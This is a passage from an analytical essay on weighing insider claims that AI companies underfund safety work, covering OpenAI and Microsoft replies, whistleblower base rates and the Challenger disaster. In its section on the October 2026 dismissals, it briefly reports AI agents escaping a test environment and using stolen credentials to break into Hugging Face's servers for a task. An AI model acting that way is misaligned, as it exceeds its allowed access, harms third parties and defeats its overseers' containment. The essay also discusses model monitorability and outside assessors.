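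### Three accusations in one week

In May 2024 OpenAI faced several accusations, and Kahn recorded its answers to three of them. The actress Scarlett Johansson suspected the company of imitating her voice in ChatGPT. OpenAI denied using her voice and said it had paid another actress, whom it could not legally name. After Vox reported on the exit agreements, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

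Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him for his work and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each model. They called for rigorous testing, "world-class security" and a tight feedback loop, but did not address compute.

Within a few days, OpenAI's leaders answered two accusations with a specific fact but did not answer the third. If Leike's team had received all the chips it asked for, the leaders could have said so in one sentence. Their silence is evidence that he was right, but only modest evidence, because his complaint was a single vague line in a series of posts about priorities, and the two men may have thought it petty to argue about chips with a respected colleague who had just left.

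The post may even help explain the shortage. Kahn understood it to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful ones safe. The Superalignment team existed to do that theoretical work, so executives who had come to prefer testing would have had a reason to turn down its requests. They might have been right that testing prevents more harm, but in July 2023 they had promised the compute to the theoretical work.

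Kahn then put much more specific claims to OpenAI, including the names of two executives, and neither the company nor the executives responded. An innocent company has more reason to answer a specific claim than a vague one, so this silence is slightly stronger evidence than the gap in Altman and Brockman's post. But OpenAI's press office was dealing with the other two stories that week.

Another way to judge a restated commitment is to check where else the company has used it. When thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn" in June 2024, Platformer reported that an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was "proud of our track record" on safe systems and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In August the company gave nearly the same answer to the claim that almost half of its long-term safety staff had left. Since the June letter was about the right to criticise rather than headcount, the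 August answer was probably written before anyone checked how many staff had left.

### What Microsoft counted

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest investor, had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team. The team, which helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other parts of the company and left about seven.

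Microsoft did not deny any of this. It replied that over the past six years it had "increased the number of people across our product teams" and in its rule-setting Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That May, it said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

In its reply, Microsoft concedes that it closed the team but disputes the broader claim that it was cutting its whole effort on responsible AI. That objection has some force, because 129 full-time staff is far more than the 30 the team had at its largest. It would have been wrong to say that the layoffs ended ethics work at Microsoft.

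But the comparison covers too long a period to show a recent cut. Suppose Microsoft had 50 people on this work in 2017, 450 in 2021 and 350 in 2023 (the first two figures are invented). It could truthfully report a sevenfold increase over six years, even though the number had fallen by more than a fifth in the last two.

The category is also wide. If the roughly 220 part-time people each spent a fifth of their week on responsible AI, they would equal 44 full-time jobs, bringing the total to about 173, half the headline figure. The reorganisation could even have raised the number Microsoft was boasting about. Moving 20 people from a specialist team to product teams increases the number "across our product teams" by 20, even if they then spend most of their time on something else. Altman widened the category in much the same way when he later restated OpenAI's compute pledge as a share for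 safety "across the entire company".

To check a reply like this, a reader needs the company to report how many of the same kind of worker it had just before and just after the alleged cut. Microsoft would have had to say how many people did this work full time in September 2022 and in April 2023.

### The case for the company

Companies have reasonable grounds for these replies. One is that safety work can be spread across an organisation. An engineer who builds a filter for a chatbot, or a tester who sits with the people training a model, may prevent more harm than a researcher in a separate safety department. A critic who counts only that department's staff will miss both.

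A separate team can also be a bad structure. After the Superalignment team's leaders left, OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research organisation. The Information defended this in an article headed "Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea". Several AI safety experts had told its reporter that separating the team may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set safety staff and everyone else against each other. Those experts were anonymous too, so we can't tell whether any had worked at OpenAI.

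The argument might also explain the shortage. A team that the rest of the company sees as outsiders will tend to lose when managers divide up compute, especially after its one influential member leaves. If so, the researchers could get more compute after the reorganisation than before, because they would be working on projects that others in the company want to succeed.

The same article gave reasons for scepticism. The new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, and the new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board, consisted of four of the board's eight members, including him. Researchers may also find it harder to object to a product's release if they report to its managers. Work on superintelligence alignment is unusually hard to spread across teams, because it concerns models that don't exist yet and no product team needs the results this year.

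A company can back up the claim that "the work continues in other teams". OpenAI could say how many of the roughly 25 people on the Superalignment team were doing similar research a year later, and whether they had more compute or less. Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of OpenAI's 30 long-term safety staff remained by August 2024 suggests that much of the work did not continue, though OpenAI never gave its own count. The reorganisation of May 2024 also doesn't address the complaint about compute, which concerned the months before it.

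Companies also treat how they divide their compute as a trade secret, although Anthropic published its 6 per cent figure. A company afraid to release even one percentage could show its records to an auditor, who would report only whether the critic's figure was right.

Finally, a company that publicly accuses a named former employee of misconduct and can't prove it may be sued for defamation, and its lawyers will want to withhold evidence they might need in court. Vague statements about a dismissal are therefore normal, including from companies that acted properly. These legal concerns are a reason to be vague about the person's conduct, but not about how many chips her team had. If she publicly agrees to let the company release her file, it has little reason to be vague about her conduct either.

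### Criticism of the accuser

When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, it accused him and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had spent time on safety work, of leaking. The Information reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive material.

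If the company accuses an insider of breaking a rule about documents, that usually has little bearing on whether her claim about resources is true, because she could have broken the rule and still reported her team's budget correctly. The exception is an accusation of dishonesty. If she altered a spreadsheet, for example, that would be a good reason to distrust her figures.

An accusation of leaking can support the critic's claim. If a researcher publishes a compute figure and her company says she disclosed confidential information, the company has nearly admitted that the figure is real, because an invented number is not confidential. A company that believed the number was wrong would be more likely to say so.

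### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang began with a security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang helped run the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

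The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and told reporters there was a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and each posted an account on social media.

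Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and Korbak "made every effort" to follow the ones that existed.

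Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Messages from her account and the executive's appeared in one inbox. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

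Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still read a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. He said he had kept board members and senior executives informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

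All three denied being the source of The Information's 1 September article about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model. They said the leak had harmed their own work. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared memo to the board, which nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quotes the company's praise for the three and for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". The reply combined thanks, a restated commitment, criticism of the accusers and a bare denial.

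The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three or that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, and Wang accepts that she opened a message meant for someone else. Both also say they want monitorable models and outside assessors.

They disagree about whether the three broke any rules and about why OpenAI acted. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but the letter describes policies that were changing by the week. Comparing a dated copy of the policy on outside investigators with Korbak's messages to METR would help greatly in showing who is right.

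OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, which rule they broke or who received the information. Forlini notes that the company did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the reason that Korbak says it gave him. The three have produced no document or witness to show that their safety work was the reason for their dismissal, and Balesni presented his explanation as a belief. They also say only that they don't "believe" they went outside their jobs, so they may have committed a breach without recognising it.

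OpenAI's denial and Korbak's account could both be true. If managers regarded his messages to METR as mishandled information, they could fire him over the messages and still truthfully say that they don't fire people for raising concerns. The denial is also almost worthless as evidence, because hardly any company would admit to firing people for speaking up. A bare denial of a number is stronger evidence, because a leaked budget could prove it false, while a single document is unlikely to disprove a denial about motive.

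The three reported very different conduct, yet they lost their jobs at about the same time. They had also begun a joint paper on monitorability before any of them joined OpenAI. Executives who wanted the group gone might have looked for reasons to fire them. Or investigators looking into the September leak might have searched the accounts of everyone who worked on the subject and found breaches unrelated to the leak. Both explanations fit what is public. The breaches may also have been real, but managers would have forgiven them in less troublesome employees. To test that, an investigator would have to find out how OpenAI had treated other people who sent similar material outside the company or opened the wrong email.

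### The outside assessors

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

The worse of the two fears did not come true. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

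Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

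Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. But he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, and he thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. None of this shows that the dismissals caused the restrictions. OpenAI may never have intended to give outsiders everything that "employee-like" suggests, just as it may never have intended its compute pledge to be read so generously.

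### How the dispute affects later resource claims

In their letter, the three did not write that OpenAI's safety teams lacked staff, compute, money or time, and they called the work with outside auditors one of their "proudest achievements". Three dismissals also don't amount to starving a team of staff unless OpenAI leaves the posts empty. The episode on its own is therefore not evidence that OpenAI underfunds safety.

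Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, which would reduce how much we can expect to hear from insiders. They had been outside the company for only about a week, so they must have learned this from people still there, who would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names. Such fear was not new. In August 2024 Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported. The next critical letter from OpenAI's staff would offer a rough test. If the share of anonymous signers is much higher than on letters that made similar demands before October 2026, the claim that the dismissals made staff afraid becomes more believable.

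Whatever OpenAI's real reason was, its staff now know that it will dismiss safety researchers over how they handle information. Safety resource figures are nearly always confidential, so a researcher who might once have told a reporter that her team had 2 per cent of the compute may now say only that it was short of chips, or say nothing. Readers should therefore be less suspicious than before when a current OpenAI employee is vague, and read less into her colleagues' silence.

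The assessors might offer a way round this, though the tasks OpenAI has announced for them concern the behaviour and monitoring of models rather than budgets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Suppose an approved employee tells them that a monitor checks only a tenth of what it should because her team can't get the chips. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, though, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This would be more informative than an ordinary "no comment", because OpenAI would have seen the specific statement and had the records to check it.

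## How often whistleblowers prove right

A leaked page or an evasive reply makes a claim more or less likely, so a reader needs some idea of how likely it was beforehand. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often similar claims have turned out true. Nobody seems to have compiled one for claims that AI companies starve their safety teams. Figures from other fields range from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent, mostly because each is based on a different definition of being right.

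### Company hotlines

NAVEX, which sells software for internal whistleblowing, publishes the largest set of figures. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 44 per cent of the allegations correct or partly correct. This substantiation rate was 41 per cent in 2022 and a record 46 per cent in 2024.

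The rate can differ from the share of reports that were true, because NAVEX leaves out cases that ended for "insufficient information" and counts partly correct reports as successes. If a company confirms 35 of 100 allegations, rejects 45 and closes 20 for lack of information, its rate is 35 ÷ 80, or 44 per cent rather than 35. If a researcher reported that her team had 2 per cent of the compute when it really had 4, her report might well count as a success.

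A bigger problem is that each company judges complaints about itself. The share of complaints upheld ranged from 8 to 83 per cent, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenth of organisations. Staff honesty surely doesn't vary enough between companies to explain that range, so much of it must come from how investigators work and what people use the hotline for.

The subject of the complaint matters a lot too. These rates pool the reports from all the organisations.

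| Subject of the report | Correct or partly correct | Share of reports that were anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% | 7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% | 21% |
| Data privacy | 74% | 8% |
| Health and safety | 64% | 30% |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% | 29% |
| Harassment | 45% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 32% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 16% | 31% |

None of NAVEX's 24 categories covers teams that lack staff or equipment. But investigators confirm most allegations about things that leave a trace, such as missing property, and far fewer that depend on why a manager did something, such as discrimination. A claim that a safety team got 100 of the 500 chips it asked for is more like an allegation of missing property, while a claim that managers refused the rest because they don't care about safety is more like one of discrimination.

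### Why anonymous reports do worse

The median organisation confirmed 50 per cent of the reports from people who gave their names and 34 per cent of the anonymous ones. Investigators find it harder to confirm a true report if they can't question the person who made it, and only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters went back to the system after filing. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anonymous reporters are less truthful.

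That difficulty could explain the whole gap. Suppose that 60 per cent of both named and anonymous reports are true, and that investigators never confirm a false one. Suppose they confirm 83 per cent of true reports when they can question the reporter and 45 per cent when they can't. They would then confirm 0.60 × 0.83, or 50 per cent, of named reports. If they could question 31 per cent of anonymous reporters, they would confirm 0.60 × (0.31 × 0.83 + 0.69 × 0.45), or 34 per cent, of anonymous reports.

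Anonymous reporters also tend to make claims about subjects where proof is hard to find. Two in five discrimination reports were anonymous, compared with fewer than one in ten data privacy reports. Reports made online proved right more often than those made by telephone (39 per cent against 33), although online reporters were much more likely to withhold their names.

The 34 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often anonymous sources in stories about AI companies are right, because reporters usually know who those sources are and can question them again. The rate for named reports is probably a better guide.

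### Studies of corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, auditors in 10 per cent, and the SEC, the US markets regulator, in 7 per cent.

The study doesn't measure how often whistleblowers are right, though journalists sometimes cite figures like these as evidence that they are reliable. It began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed, among others, those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, so an employee who wrongly accused her company would almost never have been included. The study includes 27 cases that employees exposed, but it doesn't show whether 30 employees made accusations in those years or 3,000.

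*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined 934 employee complaints with records of every federal enforcement action for misleading financial reports since 2002. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and executives paid larger penalties, guilty executives got longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. This suggests that whistleblowers brought useful evidence, though they may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds. But the study covers only cases where regulators took action, so it can't show how many of the 934 complaints were right.

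A 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal started from the accusations instead, which is the better design for this purpose. They gathered employees' complaints to the government and allegations in the press, then followed the accused companies. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reports that these companies went on to suffer falls in their share price, corrections to their accounts and lawsuits from shareholders. The allegations were therefore informative, but a public accusation can itself bring in lawyers and make auditors look harder, and a company can be sued without having done anything wrong. Dyck and colleagues thought that the government complaints probably included more frivolous ones than their own sample did.

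The remaining study looks at complaints that never became public. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained data from NAVEX on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and lower government fines. In an earlier version of the work, which Stubben and Welch described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies that used their hotlines more by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

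Companies with more internal reports did better, which would be hard to explain if most reports were baseless. The reports needn't have caused the better results, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Either way, a large number of internal complaints is weak evidence that a company is badly run. If one AI company's staff complain more than another's about a shortage of chips, they may just feel safer complaining.

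### What official outcomes measure

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Department of Justice investigates each suit in secret and then decides whether to join it. In 2011 it said it joined about a quarter. Dey and colleagues analysed 5,138 of these suits from 1994 to 2012 and found that fewer than 30 per cent of those with available court papers ended in a settlement.

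They take this to mean that most of the suits lacked merit "or sufficiently strong evidence". An accurate accusation may fail for lack of documents, and the department may decline a sound case because too little money is at stake. But some companies settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial. About 2,500 suits from the period were still under seal, some because investigators hadn't finished, so nobody knows how including them would change the rate.

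Seniority made little difference. Suits brought by ordinary employees settled 25 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for middle managers and 33 per cent for senior managers. A vice president's accusation deserves only slightly more initial trust than a junior engineer's.

The success rate looks far lower at the SEC, which pays people whose tips lead to large penalties. Clifford Chance's *The Whistle Keeps on Blowing* (2022) reports that the SEC received 12,300 tips and made 103 awards in the 2022 fiscal year. That ratio, 0.8 per cent, doesn't measure how many tips were true. Awards come years after the tips that earned them, and the SEC pays only if a case produces more than $1 million in penalties. An accurate tip may also concern something too small to pursue or something the SEC already knew. Call and colleagues note that only 34 people had received awards in the programme's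 first five years.

The sums awarded are no better a guide to accuracy. Better Markets (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that one whistleblower received almost $279 million in May 2023. That is more than the total of about $229 million that the SEC paid in 103 awards the previous fiscal year.

Rulings on retaliation are the easiest to misread, because they settle whether an employer illegally punished someone for making a report, not whether the report was true. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles complaints from employees who say that a company punished them for reporting financial misconduct. Between 2006 and 2016, only 20 per cent of these complaints ended well for the employee, and the agency dismissed 66 per cent. An employee can win if she reasonably believed in a fraud that never happened, and she can lose even if she was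 right, for instance because she missed the filing deadline or because the company would have dismissed her anyway. Similarly, if Devin Kim wins his case against xAI, the court may have decided only why Jimmy Ba fired him, not whether xAI tested its models properly.

### Rewards and grievances

Dey and colleagues tested whether larger rewards tempt whistleblowers to make baseless accusations, as critics argue. They used three appeals court decisions, from 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States but not in others. Where the rewards had grown, suits rose by 6.9 per cent. The share of suits that settled also rose slightly, as did the share that the government joined. If 28 of every 100 suits had settled before and all the additional ones had been worthless, the settlement rate would have dropped to about 26 per cent (28 ÷ 106.9).

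This is fairly good evidence that larger rewards didn't attract mainly false claims. It isn't conclusive, because the 1994 decision also gave whistleblowers more freedom to settle and gave the government a new reason to join suits, which was to oversee those settlements. Both rates could have risen even if the claims were no better.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where rewards for whistleblowers are common because the government is a big customer, against 14 per cent in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, but shareholders filed those lawsuits, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many employees made false accusations.

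There is less evidence about grievances. In the same study, 29 per cent of the employees whose names were public had also sued for wrongful dismissal. The study includes only cases that passed its filters, so an employee can evidently have a grievance against her company and still be right about it. But this is only about five people, and the study leaves out employees with grievances who were wrong.

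Whether a whistleblower was personally involved in a problem may affect whether their report is substantiated. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an analysis of more than two million hotline reports from 2004 to 2017. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a report from someone who had heard about a problem than from someone who had experienced it. For example, if they confirmed 40 per cent of firsthand reports, they would confirm about 59 per cent of secondhand ones.

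One explanation, quoted in NAVEX's *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, is that secondhand reports involve "less emotion and bias". The article also acknowledges that a firsthand account of any single event will usually be more reliable, and that people report different kinds of problems firsthand than secondhand. An employee who reports her own mistreatment may be describing a private conversation, while a stock count may be able to confirm her report of a colleague's theft. The result therefore doesn't mean that secondhand claims about a compute budget are more reliable than an account from the person who managed it.

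The substantiation rate may also reflect managers' judgments more than reporters' accuracy. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues found that managers consider secondhand reports more credible than firsthand ones and are more likely to act on them. If managers trust calm bystanders more than angry victims, they will substantiate more of the bystanders' reports even if both groups are equally accurate.

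Overall, the evidence doesn't justify heavily discounting a whistleblower's claim just because they have something to gain. But it comes mostly from systems where making a false claim takes time and legal fees, and where someone investigates. A former employee who posts an accusation about a safety budget on social media faces much less scrutiny.

### A starting probability for AI companies

Giving a safety team too few chips is usually legal and no agency investigates it, so even an accurate report would rarely earn an SEC award or support a False Claims Act suit. The SEC's 0.8 per cent is therefore unusable as a starting point, and the False Claims Act's 25 to 30 per cent is too low. Collections of proven frauds overstate how often insiders are right, because they exclude wrong accusations. Famous cases like Boeing's do too, since people remember them largely because the insiders were right.

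Hotline rates are the best of the available figures, because they start from everyone who complained and don't require a crime. They still need correcting for investigators' mistakes. Suppose that investigators confirm a share t of true reports and a share f of false ones. If a share p of all reports is true, then

substantiation rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

which rearranges to

p = (substantiation rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

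Nobody has measured t and f, so the table tries three guesses.

| How investigators behave | True share of named reports (rate 50%) | True share of all reports (rate 44%) | True share of anonymous reports (rate 34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: confirm 90% of true reports and 20% of false ones | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| Middling: confirm 80% and 10% | 57% | 49% | 34% |
| Strict: confirm 70% and 5% | 69% | 60% | 45% |

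The strict row probably fits complaints about senior managers best, since their own company is judging them. The estimates in the last column are probably too low, because they rest on the assumption that investigators can confirm an anonymous report as easily as a named one. The estimates in the other columns range from 34 to 69 per cent.

Applying this range to AI companies takes some guesswork. Journalists drop many claims they can't support, as Farrow did with the rumours about Altman, so the ones they publish should be true more often than the average hotline report. But people who talk to the press or post online don't have to face an investigator who can check the records, and they often leave "safety" or "compute" undefined. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. The hotline figures also count partly correct reports as successes, so it makes sense to lower the top of the range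 a little.

If a claim is specific enough to check and comes from someone who was in a position to know, a defensible starting probability that it is true is therefore 35 to 65 per cent, or 50 as a single number. "My team got much less than we were promised" belongs near the top of that range, while "My team got 1.5 per cent of the company's compute" belongs near the bottom because it can be wrong in more ways, including about the company's total.

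Claims about managers' motives should start at a lower probability. The rates for retaliation and discrimination are 16 and 32 per cent, which become 17 and 42 per cent under the strict row's assumptions. A reader could reasonably start at 20 to 40 per cent for the claim that a company withheld chips because its leaders didn't value safety, even if she is already fairly sure that it withheld them.

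These starting figures already reflect that somebody complained, because a hotline rate covers only reported problems. A reader who starts at 50 per cent and then raises the probability because an insider has spoken out is counting the same complaint twice. She should adjust her estimate only for what she learns beyond the claim itself, such as how the insider knew the claimed figure, whether a document supports it, and how many colleagues were free to speak but said nothing.

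## NASA, Boeing and Facebook: allegations later tested by investigations

Hotline figures show how often employers agree with the people who complain, but not which parts of a complaint tend to hold up. For that, it helps to look at cases where investigators with the power to compel evidence later examined the records. Insiders at Boeing, at Facebook, and at NASA and its contractors said that the people responsible for safety lacked staff, time, money or independence, and later investigations tested much of what they said.

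These cases can't raise the starting probability that a claim about an AI company is true, because most of them got a thorough investigation only after people had died. Suppose 1,000 safety teams complain of a shortage and half are right. If disasters follow 2 per cent of the correct complaints and 0.2 per cent of the others, there will be 11 disasters, 10 of them after a correct complaint. Someone who read only about the disasters would conclude that insiders are right 91 per cent of the time. Investigators also know how events turned out, which makes old warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

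### Challenger and the seal team

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the company's work.

Thiokol's engineers had been complaining in writing for months. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly asked the vice president of engineering to dedicate a team to the joint, and warned that the company could otherwise lose a flight. The vice president announced a task force three weeks later. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who worked with it, began a report with the word "HELP!". He wrote that only 8 to 10 engineers were committed to the task force, that the people assigned from manufacturing and quality had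 too much other work, and that others whose help it needed were "generating plenty of resistance". Three days later Boisjoly complained that management wasn't supporting the team. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, published these memos and another by S. R. Stein that made the same complaint.

The memos are much better evidence than most public statements by people who have left AI companies. The people who wrote them worked on the problem, gave a number, asked for something specific and had no audience outside the company. Years later, in the Online Ethics Center's *Frustration with Lack of Management Support*, Boisjoly told the same story, recalling that managers never gave the team the resources it needed. In his notebook entry for 15 August 1985, which the Online Ethics Center also quotes, he wrote that a first attempt to form the team in July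 had "virtually failed". Hindsight can't have influenced that entry, because he wrote it five months before the accident.

The managers' reply at the time was also specific, but it turned out to be wrong. On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seal was a critical matter, but that the shuttle could safely keep flying if the joints met certain conditions, including a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. The Rogers Commission later concluded that the higher pressure was itself a likely cause of the damage, because it blew holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the O-rings. When NASA's head of space flight heard a similar assurance that summer, Marshall had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had suffered erosion.

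Some warnings also weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. Mann, a NASA manager, received a memo from his subordinate Cook about leaks in the booster seals, then questioned the engineers Cook had interviewed. He told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he "didn't get any feeling there was a catastrophic concern". His account may be accurate. Ebeling testified that he had thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

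### The "silent safety program"

The Thiokol memos hardly concerned NASA's own safety staff, but the Rogers Commission examined their role too. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners were surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued on a telephone call that it was too cold to fly, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

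The Rogers Commission reported that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 per cent of his time on these matters for the shuttle and another spent 10 per cent, together about a third of one full-time job. At Marshall, the safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew. The commission found that cuts there and at headquarters had "seriously limited capability", and that the decline at Marshall had harmed mission safety.

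The commissioners gave equal attention to who the safety staff worked for. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware, and most of the safety offices at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida reported to the managers who prepared the shuttle for flight. Hiring more safety staff would not have made them independent of the managers whose work they checked.

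The best evidence that these weaknesses mattered is the work that nobody did. O-rings in field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger, were damaged on only one of the shuttle's first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth on. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality at Marshall, told the commission that the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" when the data is assembled properly, which his people had not done. Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the joint as having a working backup seal, even though it had officially lacked one since 1982.

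The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) gives reasons to doubt that a shortage of staff explains the accident. It agreed that NASA's safety programmes were "grossly inadequate", but wrote only that disproportionate cuts to safety staff "may have occurred" and "may have limited" their ability to review others' work. It disagreed with the commission about the underlying problem, which it thought was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Those people had the information about the joint, and at least one detailed briefing had taken place at headquarters.

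*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, shows how little work it would have taken to link O-ring problems to cold weather. Before the accident, the shuttle had launched 20 times at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer, and three of those flights had problems with O-rings in the field joints. All four flights launched below 63 degrees had them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with problems is about 1 in 300. The forecast for Challenger's final launch was 29 degrees. Anyone with the flight records and graph paper could have spotted the pattern in an afternoon. To find it and act on it, NASA needed somebody whose job was to look and whom managers would listen to, not a large safety department.

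According to the same chapter, Marshall's managers didn't pass on the bad news because of "confidence that the joint was not hazardous" rather than a conspiracy to hide problems. Thiokol's managers did have a commercial reason to please NASA that January, because they were negotiating while NASA looked for a second supplier. But Marshall's managers seem to have been sincere and badly wrong. Ebeling's complaint that the team lacked people and cooperation held up well, but a claim that managers knowingly risked the crew to save money would not have.

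In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. This failure had nothing to do with money. Johnson's own director of safety had proposed the change to streamline the system. Someone who looks only at a safety department's headcount will miss changes like this, in which the department weakens itself.

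### Columbia and the cuts of the 1990s

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. Some insiders had warned about cuts to the programme since the mid-1990s. Their warnings were more like the resource claims about AI companies than the Thiokol memos were.

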